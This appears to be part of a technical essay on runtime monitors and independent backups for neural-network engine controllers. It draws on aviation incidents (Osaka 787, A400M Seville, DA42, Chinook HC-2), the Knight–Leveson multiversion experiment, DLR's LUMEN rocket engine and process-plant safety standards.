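### What the simulations leave open for a neural network

Neither study used a neural network. In both, the monitor checked a controller that engineers had designed around an explicit engine model, and the researchers chose the faults. A monitor that catches faults its designers thought of may still miss unexpected ones that training can produce. For instance, a network could be slightly wrong only in a narrow range of speeds, so the fault could end before reaching any detection threshold.

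There were also too few faults to estimate $m$, which would require a large sample of faults that occurred about as often as they would in service. The 2018 study assumed that all the sensors and actuators worked, and both studies moved the throttle gently. Wong and colleagues took five seconds to make a movement that a pilot might make in 0.15 seconds, because the fast version always triggered the protection logic.

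The backup was another piece of software in the same simulation, so the studies do not show whether a hydromechanical control could take over as smoothly, or whether a software backup would keep working if its processor failed.

Researchers have begun testing monitors with learned controllers elsewhere in aviation. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) examines how a monitor affects safety, mission success and computing load when a learned controller flies between waypoints. This work is also in simulation and doesn't involve an engine.

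### Missed faults and false alarms

Reverting at a smaller shortfall would shorten the nine-second delay. Schierman and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the expected EPR because sensor noise, the weather and errors in the engine model can all make a healthy engine fall short of it. They warn that a threshold of 98% or 99% would cause false alarms.

A rough calculation shows how steep the trade is. In their test the EPR took nine seconds to fall by 10%, or about 1.1% per second. Suppose that the fall is steady, that random noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1%, and that the monitor makes 50 independent checks per second:

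| Shortfall that triggers reversion | Delay | False alarms from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 seconds | 4,100 per hour |
| 4% | 3.6 seconds | 6 per hour |
| 6% | 5.4 seconds | 1 per 5,600 hours |
| 10% | 9 seconds | Practically none |

Random noise is the easy part of the problem. If the monitor raises an alarm only after five checks in a row show a shortfall of more than 3%, noise alone would cause a false alarm about once in a billion hours, and the delay would be under three seconds.

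Lasting differences between the engine and its model are much harder to handle. If the stored map is 5% too high for a worn engine on a hot day, every check will show a 5% shortfall, and waiting for more checks won't help. The threshold has to be larger than the biggest error in the map, and any fault smaller than the threshold goes undetected. The map would have to be very accurate for the monitor to stay within the regulators' 3% allowance for undetected thrust changes during take-off. Better models of individual engines would probably improve detection more than cleverer alarm logic would.

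The right threshold also depends on what the monitor does when it raises the alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller is faulty, given everything the sensors show. It makes sense to intervene when

$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{false}$$

where $C_{miss}$ is the harm from leaving a faulty controller in charge and $C_{false}$ is the harm from removing a good one. If a missed fault is 100 times as harmful as a needless change to a conventional controller, the monitor should act once $p$ exceeds about 1%. If a needless intervention is just as harmful as a missed fault, it should wait until $p$ exceeds 50%.

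Switching to a good backup is a fairly minor intervention, although in the 2018 simulation it delayed take-off thrust by about seven seconds. Shutting down the engine is a much more serious one.

### Two working engines shut down at Osaka

On 17 January 2019, an All Nippon Airways Boeing 787-8 landed at Osaka's Itami airport with 118 people on board, and both engines shut down as it rolled along the runway. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner JA825A, Thursday 17 January 2019*, a record compiled from news and unofficial sources, lists no injuries. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* reported that the crew and technicians tried for 40 minutes to restart the engines before the aircraft was towed away.

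Aviation Week's *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown* reports that the airline investigated and concluded that there had been no engine failure. The airline said that a safeguard had activated properly on both engines and stopped their thrust. It said the safeguard is meant to keep the aircraft stable after landing, when thrust changes from reverse back to forward, and can't act until it detects that the landing gear is on the ground.

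Boeing's Thrust Control Malfunction Accommodation system exists because an engine stuck at high thrust can push an aircraft off the runway before the crew can react. According to a report relayed by AVweb, Boeing warned in a service bulletin that mishandling the thrust-reverser controls could trigger the system.

The airline's account establishes that the protection acted on working engines, but it doesn't explain the sequence. A detailed explanation comes from an unofficial source, a discussion on a pilots' forum. One of the contributors in flash8 and Dave Therhino (2020), *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing*, describes a similar event in 2016, after having seen a detailed report on it, and assumes that the Osaka event was much the same:

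1. The aircraft floated just above the runway, low enough for its radio altimeters to unlock the thrust reversers.
2. The crew selected full reverse thrust before the wheels touched down, and the engines began to speed up.
3. The crew quickly moved the levers back to idle reverse, but the engines needed time to slow down.
4. The wheels touched the ground and the protection became active. It found the levers at idle and the engines still turning fast, which matched its definition of a stuck engine.

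The software kept no record of what the pilots had commanded before touchdown, so it couldn't distinguish an engine that was failing to slow down from one that had only just received the command. Each engine had its own copy of the protection, but both copies received nearly identical inputs and produced the same wrong result. According to the same post, a software update later removed the weakness.

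Later contributors to the thread, oldmacdonald757, Someone Somewhere and colleagues (2025), say that a shutdown requires the aircraft to be on the ground with the lever at idle, and the engine to be above idle speed and not slowing down normally. One of them says that engineers set the expected slowdown rates from flight tests and add a margin of about 20%. That margin covers variation between engines, but no margin would have fixed a calculation that started from the wrong moment.

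The same protection could also miss real faults. The FAA announced in *Petition for Exemption* (August 2016) that Boeing was seeking time to correct the 787's design, which didn't properly handle some single failures that could cause uncommanded high thrust. Boeing planned to have the correction in production aircraft by the end of 2018. In a second notice that day, the FAA said Boeing also wanted relief from the single-failure rule for cases where high thrust coincided with a strong crosswind.

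Such faults are rare, but they do happen. The FAA proposed a directive covering General Electric's GEnx engines after one lost thrust control in service and went to high thrust without a command. According to the FAA exemption text quoted in flash8 and Dave Therhino's thread, existing aircraft have about one such event per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, if a protection system shut down a healthy engine once per million hours, ten of every eleven shutdowns would be mistakes.

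Boeing let the system act only on the ground, where losing both engines is much less dangerous than in the air. As a result, it can't help if an engine goes to high thrust in the last seconds before touchdown. A monitor for a learned fuel controller couldn't be limited to the ground, since it would be most needed during take-off and climb. It would have to hand over control to something that keeps the engine running.

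### Predicting the backup's path

A monitor can gain time by predicting how a recovery would go, so that it needn't wait for a limit to be broken. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if its backup manoeuvre began immediately. The usual backup is a level 180-degree turn away from the boundary. The smallest safety margin along that simulated path, $h$, determines how much control the pilot keeps:

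$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $u$ is the command sent to the aircraft, and $\beta$ sets how close to the boundary the system starts to intervene. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the backup supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero.

Control shifts gradually instead of switching at a single moment, so the repeated reversions in the 2014 engine study can't occur in the same form. A false alarm also does less harm, because a small error in $h$ changes the command only slightly.

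The team flew 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Guardrails passed every test. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the limit was 4 g and the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Guardrails clipped the command to 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds with a slight delay. NASA's simulated engine overshot its limits for a similar reason.

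These flights used a real aircraft, so they are stronger evidence than either engine study on whether a monitor can act in time. The filter worked even though its predictions came from a simple model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores the wind. But even if the 14 successes had been random, independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in five. The filter also supervised a human rather than a learned controller, although it could supervise either.

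Automatic ground-collision avoidance, also developed for the F-16, has a longer history. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Singletary and colleagues describe flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because high g-forces can make pilots black out. US Air Force F-16s have carried the system in service since 2014, and the Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This is better evidence than a test programme because the emergencies were real. But a list of rescues doesn't show what proportion of dangerous dives the system missed or how often it intervened unnecessarily.

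Both aircraft systems also have an easier task than an engine monitor in one respect. The ground and an altitude limit are in known places, and climbing or turning away from them is nearly always safe. The lower limit on an engine's thrust moves with the throttle, and recovering from too little thrust means adding fuel, which can make the compressor surge. An engine version of Guardrails would have to estimate thrust to calculate its margin, and an error in that estimate could delay the alarm or set it off on a healthy engine.

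## Does the backup fail independently, and is it good enough?

Even a perfectly timed alarm is no use if the backup has also failed or controls the engine too badly for the aircraft to land. The earlier formula for the rate of hazardous events combined both problems in $b$, the probability that the backup fails to recover the engine. It also assumed that whatever caused the controller's error did not impair the backup. Accidents show how that assumption can be wrong.

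### A shared cause sets a floor

Let $\beta$ be the fraction of the learned controller's dangerous errors whose cause also disables the backup. Reliability engineers call this the beta factor. The hazard rate becomes

$$\lambda = r\,\bigl(\beta + (1-\beta)\,(m + (1-m)\,b)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is still the rate of dangerous errors and $m$ the probability that the monitor misses one. Better monitors and backups shrink the second term in the brackets but leave $\beta$ untouched. If the controller makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and 1% of those errors share a cause with the backup, the hazard rate can't fall below 0.00001 per hour, however good the monitor and backup are otherwise. That is the whole allowance for loss of thrust control on a turbine engine.

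| Errors that share a cause with the backup | Hazard rate with $m = b = 0.0001$ | Hazard rate with a monitor and backup otherwise perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 million hours | None |
| 0.01% | 1 in 3.3 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 830,000 hours | 1 in a million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 98,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |

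In the 1% row, making the monitor and the backup ten times better would cut the hazard rate by less than 2%. The rate could fall to one event in a billion hours only if no more than one error in a million had a shared cause. A more reliable network would lower the hazard rate from shared causes in proportion.

The FAA warns that electronic control raises the risk of failures that affect more than one engine, and lists five sources: electromagnetic disturbance, weak aircraft power, bad aircraft data, hidden design faults, and mistakes in specifying software or electronics. Weak aircraft power stopped both engines of a light aircraft in 2007. A bad software installation, which isn't on the list, crippled three engines of a military transport in 2015.

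### Seville, 2015: three engines with missing data

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport with four turboprop engines, crashed about 1.6 km from Seville's airport soon after taking off on a production test flight. Four of the six crew died. Spain's military investigators kept their report confidential, but Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, published extracts for Reuters and spoke to three people familiar with the inquiry. With the statements that Airbus released at the time, they give this sequence:

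1. Airbus workers installed software in the engine control units. The first attempt failed and erased data for three of the engines, and the next upload didn't restore it.
2. The crew had no warning of this on the ground.
3. After lift-off, engines 1, 2 and 3 stuck at high power and, as Airforce Technology reported from the preliminary analysis, stopped responding to the crew.
4. Air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew pulled the power levers back to flight idle.
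5. The power of the three engines fell to idle and stayed there. According to the Airbus statement in Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M* (2015), the crew tried to regain power and failed.
6. With one working engine, the aircraft came down seconds later.

The erased file held torque calibration parameters, according to an early Reuters report relayed in AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015). A turboprop's power is the torque on its shaft multiplied by the speed of rotation. A torque sensor produces a raw signal, and the control needs the calibration for that particular engine to turn the signal into a torque. Without the file, the three controls couldn't tell how much power their engines were producing. (The same early report had the engines shutting down, which the later findings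 contradict.)

Fortune (2015), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that the control program itself had no known bugs. The response to the missing data was also defensible for one engine. Regulators allow a fault to freeze an engine's fuel flow until the pilot engages a backup, and a four-engined aircraft can fly with one engine stuck at idle. But the A400M had three engines stuck at idle and no backup for the crew to engage.

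Each engine at Seville had its own control unit and its own data, so the hardware was separate. But on the ground, the same people used the same procedure and equipment on all the engines. If each engine independently lost thrust control once per 100,000 hours, three out of four would lose it in the same hour about once in 250 trillion hours. That figure doesn't apply to Seville, because the failures there had a shared cause.

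A mechanical control that worked from shaft speed and lever position might have helped, because it would not have needed the torque file. But it would have had to control the angle of the propeller blades, and the crew would have had to recognise the problem and select the backup within seconds. A check that prevented an engine from starting with missing data would have been cheaper and more reliable. The engine makers had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could cause a loss of engine data and that technicians might see no warning before take-off. The investigators judged the measures taken in response insufficient. Airbus and the engine makers still disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software.

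This precedent is awkward for a learned controller because a data file determines almost all of its behaviour. If maintenance staff load the network's 2,951 weights and the backup's acceleration table in one operation, a single failed installation could spoil both, even if the two controllers run on separate processors.

### Speyer, 2007: one voltage drop

The Diamond DA42 is a light aircraft with two diesel engines, each controlled by its own electronic unit. On 4 March 2007, a pilot at Speyer in Germany found his DA42's battery dead. Aviation Consumer's *Fate 1, FADEC 0* reports that he started both engines from a ground power unit. The manual allowed this only for the first engine and required the second to be started on the aircraft's own power, which would have shown whether the battery and electrical system could carry the load.

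Just after take-off, the pilot raised the landing gear. Its hydraulic motor drew a heavy current that the flat battery couldn't help supply, so the voltage dipped and both control units reset. The resets feathered the propellers, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow, where they give no thrust, and both engines stopped. The aircraft came down beyond the runway and broke through a fence, but nobody died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Diamond DA42 Twin Star D-GIGA, Sunday 4 March 2007* (2024).

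The control units could restart themselves, but only with enough voltage. According to AVweb's *Diamond DA42 Engine Fix*, the engines had stopped because their controls had no power, and the alternators had stopped because the engines had, so there wasn't enough voltage for a restart.

German investigators gave the root cause as taking off with an insufficiently charged battery, contrary to the flight manual, together with the momentary low voltage. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2007-0182 R1* (2007) reports that finding and adds that the underlying design weakness was engine controls "not totally independent from the aircraft electrical power supply". It also notes that a battery failure could produce the same condition without pilot error.

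The two manufacturers blamed each other. Diamond, which made the aircraft, argued that the control units from the engine maker Thielert should have kept working through a power dip of 50 milliseconds but began to reset after 1.7. The 1.7-millisecond figure comes from a post on a pilots' forum, *DA42 double engine failure*, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, a nominally minor electrical disturbance was enough to stop both engines, and the pilot's mistake only caused that disturbance.

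Separation failed here in the power supply. A second electronic channel on the same supply would probably have reset with the first. A mechanical fuel pump needs no electricity, and a diesel has no spark plugs, so a mechanical backup could have kept both engines turning, but this would have helped only if it also kept the propellers from feathering. FlightGlobal's *Twinstar take-off crash divides Diamond and Thielert* reported that Diamond had asked EASA to approve a much simpler fix, a small backup battery for each control unit. EASA ordered inspections of the engine installations and a modification to the aircraft by the end of November 2007.

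Dependence on electrical power has continued to cause trouble. In October 2022, the pilot of a Diamond DA62, a larger twin, lowered the landing gear near Dallas, heard a pop and lost the cockpit displays. A few seconds later, both engines lost power. The pilot made a forced landing on a road, and neither of the two people on board was hurt. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* classes the event as an electrical system failure.

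### When a failure spreads to the healthy engine

In these accidents, one cause affected several engines directly. A failure can also spread from one engine to another, which is a growing concern for aircraft that combine turbines with electric motors. In *Reversionary Control Modes for the Mitigation of Failures*, Simon, Chicatelli and colleagues (2024) studied a NASA airliner concept in which generators on two turbofans power a 3,500-horsepower electric fan in the tail.

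With the original control, if one turbofan fails, the tail fan's controller tries to hold the fan's speed by drawing all the fan's power from the other engine. This can happen fast enough to stall that engine's compressor and shut it down, leaving the aircraft without either turbofan.

A monitor could in theory detect the first failure and cut the tail fan's demand, but Simon and colleagues doubted that engine controls could react in time, so they split the electrical system instead. Each turbofan supplies its own circuit and half of the tail motor's power, so if one engine fails, its half of the load can't shift to the other. The backup control modes handle the remaining effects of the failure. In a test with real, scaled-down electrical hardware and simulated engines, the modes detected the failures and handled them. The split made the monitor's task easier, which probably explains much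 of this success.

### The Chinook: a backup in the same box

In the early 1990s the Royal Air Force upgraded its Chinooks, large twin-engine transport helicopters, to the HC-2, replacing a hydromechanical engine control with a FADEC. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes the FADEC as having one main computer per engine, each with a primary channel and a reversionary channel, which was the backup for metering fuel. Both channels were in the same control unit, and the fuel-metering parts for both were in a single assembly on the engine.

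Shared housing means that someone has to show the channels wouldn't fail together, though it doesn't prove that they would. In 1993 the RAF's testers at Boscombe Down told the Ministry of Defence that they couldn't verify the software or adequately quantify the system's unpredictable performance.

An outside company, EDS-Scicon, had tried static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. It stopped after 17% of the code, having made 485 observations. There are two accounts of why:

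- The ministry, in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, said that the documentation didn't suit this kind of analysis. It said that most of the observations concerned errors in the documents and that none was considered safety-critical.
- Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* said that the company gave up because it found so many anomalies. The trade paper was campaigning for a new investigation into a crash of the helicopter.

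A second article, Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty*, reports about 240 anomalies in the primary channel, 80 in the backup and 150 in the traceability of the documents. Only a third therefore concerned documentation, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim that most did. An anomaly is a reviewer's query, and nobody has shown how many of these could have made an engine malfunction. Still, the 80 in the backup suggest that its role as a backup did not ensure clean software.

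The 1993 documents that Computer Weekly later published in *Chinook Mk2* (2010) are harsher. They describe a "positively dangerous" flaw and less than 100 hours of testing, "five orders of magnitude too small". Taken literally, that means 10 million hours of testing were needed, which would support a claim of one failure in about 2 million hours.

The testers could not verify the software, so they looked for ways to depend on it less. They recommended extra checks of the overspeed protection before flight, and landing as soon as possible if an engine switched to its reversionary mode or behaved oddly. They also recommended a weight limit of 18 tonnes so that the helicopter could still land safely on one engine. The ministry accepted these restrictions and released the HC-2 for service in November 1993.

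#### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994 an HC-2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, in an area of low cloud and fog, killing all 29 people on board. The helicopter had no flight recorder or cockpit voice recorder, fire damaged most of the wreckage, and nobody has established the cause.

The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had most probably chosen too slow a rate of climb to clear the hill. Two senior officers who reviewed its work went further and found both pilots grossly negligent. The accident investigator who examined the wreckage found that both engines had been operating normally. He found no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. He also said he couldn't verify that the helicopter had been serviceable before it struck the ground.

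Some evidence has sustained suspicion of the engine controls. One control unit held a fault code. In Hansard (2001), the ministry attributed the code to a "soft fault" at some point in the unit's life that couldn't affect safe operation. The same helicopter had earlier suffered an uncommanded rise in one engine's speed and temperature. According to an extract from the board's findings in Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters*, engineers could not diagnose the rise satisfactorily and replaced both the engine unit and its control unit.

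Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2000 that the faults in the FADEC made it very difficult to rule out a technical contribution to the crash. A House of Lords committee said in 2002 that the evidence didn't justify the finding of negligence. Computer Weekly's *Victory! Lords confirm CW stand* reported that the Lords could not rule out an engine surge related to the FADEC, and its headline presented this as confirmation that a software flaw could have caused the crash. The wreckage preserved so little that failing to rule out a cause is weak evidence for it.

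Philip and colleagues recommended in 2011 that the government set aside the finding of negligence, but they didn't offer a technical explanation in its place. Under RAF rules, investigators could find dead aircrew negligent only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever", and they concluded that there was doubt. Families of the victims have since sought a new investigation, partly over whether the helicopter was airworthy. STV News' *Legal challenge over 1994 Chinook crash thrown out by High Court judge* reports that the court refused their claim in 2026 because they had brought it too late, so the ruling doesn't settle the cause.

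It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a mechanical backup would have saved this helicopter. The documented failure is in the assurance, since the RAF put a control into service when its own testers could verify neither the main channel nor, as far as the record shows, the backup. In 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software, the ministry used a statistical analysis of the HC-2's operation to raise the weight limit to the design maximum of 24.5 tonnes, so experience in service provided some of the assurance that code analysis had failed to provide.

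### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The obvious remedy for shared software is to have different people write the backup. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether this makes failures independent, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write the same program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

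The programs were good by most standards. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. In fact it happened on 1,255:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
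| 8 | 2 |

These counts give a beta factor of about 2%, which is the chance that another program failed on the same input when one randomly chosen program had failed. If failures were independent, that chance would be about 0.05%. In the fuel controller's hazard sum, a $\beta$ of 2% would put the floor at one event in 50,000 hours.

Some of the coincident failures came from programmers who had made the same mistake. Others came from different mistakes that showed up on the same awkward inputs, such as points lying almost in a straight line. Telling programmers to use different methods won't necessarily remove the second kind, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

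The experiment's programmers were students, the acceptance test was short, and random inputs aren't flight conditions, so the 2% can't be used as an estimate for aviation software. Writing several versions did help. Groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The experiment refutes the assumption that failure probabilities can safely be multiplied just because the programs were written separately.

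A backup engine controller also does a simpler job than the network, to a different specification, which should reduce shared mistakes. But some engine conditions, such as a restart with hot metal parts at high altitude, are hard for any controller. The more serious danger is shared engineering data. Suppose the manufacturer uses the simulator with the misplaced stall line to train the network, set the monitor's limits and calculate the backup's acceleration table. All three are then wrong in the same direction. The network surges the engine, the monitor detects no fault, and the backup, once someone selects it, may surge the engine again.

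This is a strong reason to keep an older controller as the backup, with tables that engineers derived from tests on real compressors before anyone trained the network. Having a new team build the backup would provide less independence.

### What mechanical backups deliver

A hydromechanical backup has no software and can work without electrical power, which removes several causes of failure it could otherwise share with the primary control. The best-known modern examples are in single-engined fighters. Versions of the Pratt & Whitney F100 and the General Electric F110, which power the F-16, have an electronic primary control and a hydromechanical secondary one.

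Even a poor backup is worth carrying on an F-16, which has only one engine. If that engine fails, the pilot has to restart it, glide to a runway or eject, whereas an airliner flies on with its other engine.

The secondary control is a fairly poor backup. In secondary mode the pilot loses the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, and the exhaust nozzle stays closed. Full thrust without the afterburner is roughly 70% to 95% of normal. Most of that range is below the 90% that defines thrust control on a civil turbine aeroplane, though it is ample for getting home. The closed nozzle also raises thrust at idle, which makes the aircraft harder to slow down after landing. At supersonic speed the pilot must avoid pulling the throttle back too far, because the secondary control lacks the primary control's protection against a stall in those conditions.

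NASA also tested such a backup during its F-15 flights with the digitally controlled F100. The F-15 has two engines, which made it a safer aircraft for the test. The pilots switched to the backup at full power with and without the afterburner, then measured idle speeds and accelerations. The compressor stalled during some accelerations from idle to full power without the afterburner, depending on how quickly the pilot moved the throttle and how fast the engine was turning at idle.

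That result supports the earlier inference that a simple mechanical unit can't accelerate a modern turbofan hard without risking a surge. This limit matters most in a go-around, when the pilot breaks off a landing and needs thrust quickly. The flights provide less evidence about reversion after a real fault, because the pilots started every transfer themselves and could choose a time when the engine was steady and the aircraft was at a safe height.

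The conventional software backup in the NASA turbofan simulations took over more smoothly and could use the full acceleration table, but it depended on the same sensors and could not have survived the loss of its computer. Neither kind of backup is better in every respect, so the choice depends on which shared causes of failure the manufacturer most needs to remove. A software backup with its own processor and power supply would probably be enough to handle errors in a learned controller. Only a backup that works without electricity, or supplies its own, can handle a total loss of electrical power.

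### Keeping a backup ready

A backup can break long before anyone needs it. Suppose a mechanical backup develops a hidden fault once per 10,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. A fault then goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the backup is unavailable 0.5% of the time. The earlier examples used a failure rate of one in 10,000 attempts, and hidden faults alone would make this backup 50 times worse. To get back to one in 10,000, mechanics would have to test it every two hours, which on most aircraft means every flight.

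| Time between tests | Share of time with a hidden fault |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.01% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 0.5% |
| 500 hours | 2.5% |

A test also detects only the faults it is designed to detect. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, examined an engine failure that followed a broken wire in the fuel pressure control, and found that no specific check could have revealed the break beforehand. The same report cites a 2008 case in which a short circuit in one cable stopped the Thielert diesel of a single-engined aircraft. Dutch investigators then asked EASA to review that engine's certification and to require fail-safe design for every component, including against electronic failures.

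Electronic backups are easier to exercise. Many two-channel FADECs change the channel in command each time the engine starts, which regularly tests both channels on a running engine. If the backup runs in shadow mode, the monitor can also check that its fuel commands are sensible. The switch that would connect the backup to the fuel valve still stays idle in shadow mode, so it needs a separate test.

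Mechanical units need spare parts, a test rig, and mechanics who can adjust and overhaul them, all of which become harder to justify as the rest of the fleet goes electronic. The backup may also not be fully independent of the main control. Both usually draw on the same fuel pump and filters, so dirty fuel could stop both.

Pilots also get out of practice. At the accepted limit of one transfer to a reduced backup per 20,000 engine hours, a pilot who flies a twin-engined aircraft for 700 hours a year would meet one about every 14 years. On the old Chinook, pilots constantly trimmed the two engines by hand to keep the load shared between them. The new FADEC did this automatically, but after a failure the pilot had to trim by hand again. A pilot who had learned to fly on the new version would have had little reason to keep up the skill, and would need it while already dealing with a failure.

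The A400M crew were experienced, but the Spanish investigators found that nobody had trained them to expect stuck engines, and the aircraft's troubleshooting system didn't help them. Some experts told Reuters that the crew could have ignored the instruction to stay at 1,500 feet and climbed while they still had full power, before touching the levers. That is fair in hindsight, but the crew would have had to know within seconds that reducing power on these engines was irreversible. A backup for a learned controller should therefore take over without the crew's help and leave the thrust lever working as it did before, which is easier to arrange in software than with cams and springs.

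## Which other machines can use the same safeguard?

A conventional backup suits a jet engine because of several facts about jet engines, and other machines share only some of them. The safeguard depends on five conditions:

1. Sensors can measure how close the machine is to danger. An engine has known limits on shaft speed and temperature, although its stall margin needs an estimate.
2. A simple controller can keep the machine safe. Engineers were controlling turbofans long before anyone trained a network to do it.
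3. There is time to switch. Heavy shafts take seconds to change speed, though a slow monitor can waste those seconds.
4. The backup has its own sensors and power, so that one fault doesn't disable both controllers.
5. The machine can tolerate the state in which the backup leaves it. An airliner can fly on with reduced thrust from one engine.

These conditions don't average out. Excellent brakes are useless to a driverless car whose monitor misses the pedestrian.

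### A neural network in charge of a rocket engine

The learned jet-engine controllers described so far ran only in simulation, but the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run a complete rocket engine with a neural network controlling it. The engine, LUMEN, burns liquid oxygen and liquefied natural gas and produces about 25 kilonewtons of thrust. DLR built it for a test stand at Lampoldshausen, not for flight.

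Traudt, Armbruster and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *LUMEN*. The network adjusted four valves at once, 20 times a second, to control the pressure in the combustion chamber, the ratio of oxygen to fuel, the temperature of the injected fuel and the flow of fuel that cools the chamber. It raised the pressure from 40 to 60 bar and brought it back down while holding the other three steady. The errors stayed within the tolerance the team had set beforehand. Dresia (2025), in *Rocket Engine Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports an average error of 1.3% for a controller on the same stand.

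DLR trained the network entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. At the start of each training run, the software randomly changed the simulated engine's parameters, so the network had to learn to control many slightly different engines. This technique, called domain randomisation, only tries a large number of engines and guarantees nothing, whereas a proof can cover a whole range of them.

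A learned controller that works in simulation may not work well on the real machine. Waxenegger-Wilfing, Dresia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods for Design and Operation of Chemical Space Propulsion Engines*, trained a network to control a tiny 22-newton thruster. It hit its targets almost perfectly in simulation, but on the test stand it settled around the right values slowly and with fluctuations too strong for real use. Adler (2022), in *Design and Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Based Control*, warns that a learning algorithm tends to exploit features of the simulator that the real machine lacks. Adler also notes that the space industry's standard qualification tests don't apply to learned controllers.

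#### Detecting unfamiliar situations

DLR's work on safety assumes that a network is least reliable in situations missing from its training. In *How to Guarantee Safety for Neural Network based Rocket Engine Controllers*, Dauer, Dresia and colleagues (2025) add unexpected disturbances to the simulation and compare the controller's actions with data from real LUMEN tests. They treat certain deviations as a sign that the controller may have become unreliable. They call the method a first step, which seems right. It could supply an alarm, but the engine would still need something else to take over control, and a network can also be wrong in a familiar situation.

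DLR also plans to train the controller to avoid dangerous pump speeds and wall temperatures. This should make emergencies rarer, but it can't replace a separate monitor, because the same bad training could impair both the control and the avoidance. *Development of a Benchmark for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Bareiß, Dresia and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well learned controllers cope with faults and modelling errors, using data from LUMEN's firings.

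#### How a rocket engine meets the conditions

A rocket engine's pressures, temperatures and pump speeds can be measured, and LUMEN already had a conventional safeguard that used preset limits on such readings, known as redlines. LUMEN's first ignition attempt ended after 1.5 seconds because a reading crossed a redline. LUMEN also has a fast valve that diverts gas from the turbines in an emergency (Traudt, Börner and colleagues, 2023, *LUMEN*).

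Having enough time to react is the harder condition to meet. DLR's *Pioneering project for sustainable space technologies* warns that unstable combustion can destroy an engine in fractions of a second. DLR has predicted instabilities half a second before they began, which would give a controller like LUMEN's time to issue ten commands. But Waxenegger-Wilfing and colleagues found forecasts during ignition too inaccurate to rely on, even only 150 milliseconds ahead. They had data from few ignition tests, and an engine behaves in more complicated ways while starting.

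For steady thrust, a rocket engine could fall back on a fixed sequence of valve positions, which is how rocket engines have traditionally been run. In LUMEN's second firing, preset adjustments kept the chamber pressure roughly level without feedback. A fixed sequence is much less useful for a reusable rocket that has to throttle down and land with a worn engine. DLR wants a better controller for that job, so the backup would be weakest where the network is most needed.

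On a test stand, a rocket engine's degraded state can simply be shutdown. In flight, a launcher with several engines may be able to continue after losing one, but a rocket landing on its only working engine needs that engine to keep running.

### Process plants and the separate shutdown system

Chemical plants and refineries have used a version of this safeguard for decades. An ordinary control system runs the process, and a separate safety system stops it if a measurement passes a limit. The general standard for such safety systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries.

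Suppose a learned controller runs a reactor in which two chemicals mix and give off heat. It sets the feed and cooling to get the most product. The safety system has its own temperature sensors, logic and valve on the feed line. If the temperature passes 180 °C, the safety system cuts the power to the valve, and a spring closes it. A power failure also closes the valve, so the safety system doesn't need a separate power supply. A jet engine can't use this design, because a fuel valve that closed whenever the power failed would shut the engine down in flight.

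Under IEC 61511, engineers identify the hazards and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function needed less than about once a year, SIL 2 means it fails on fewer than one demand in 100, and SIL 3 on fewer than one in 1,000. These figures cover random hardware failures. For software, the standards prescribe development methods that get stricter as the level rises, much as DO-178C does.

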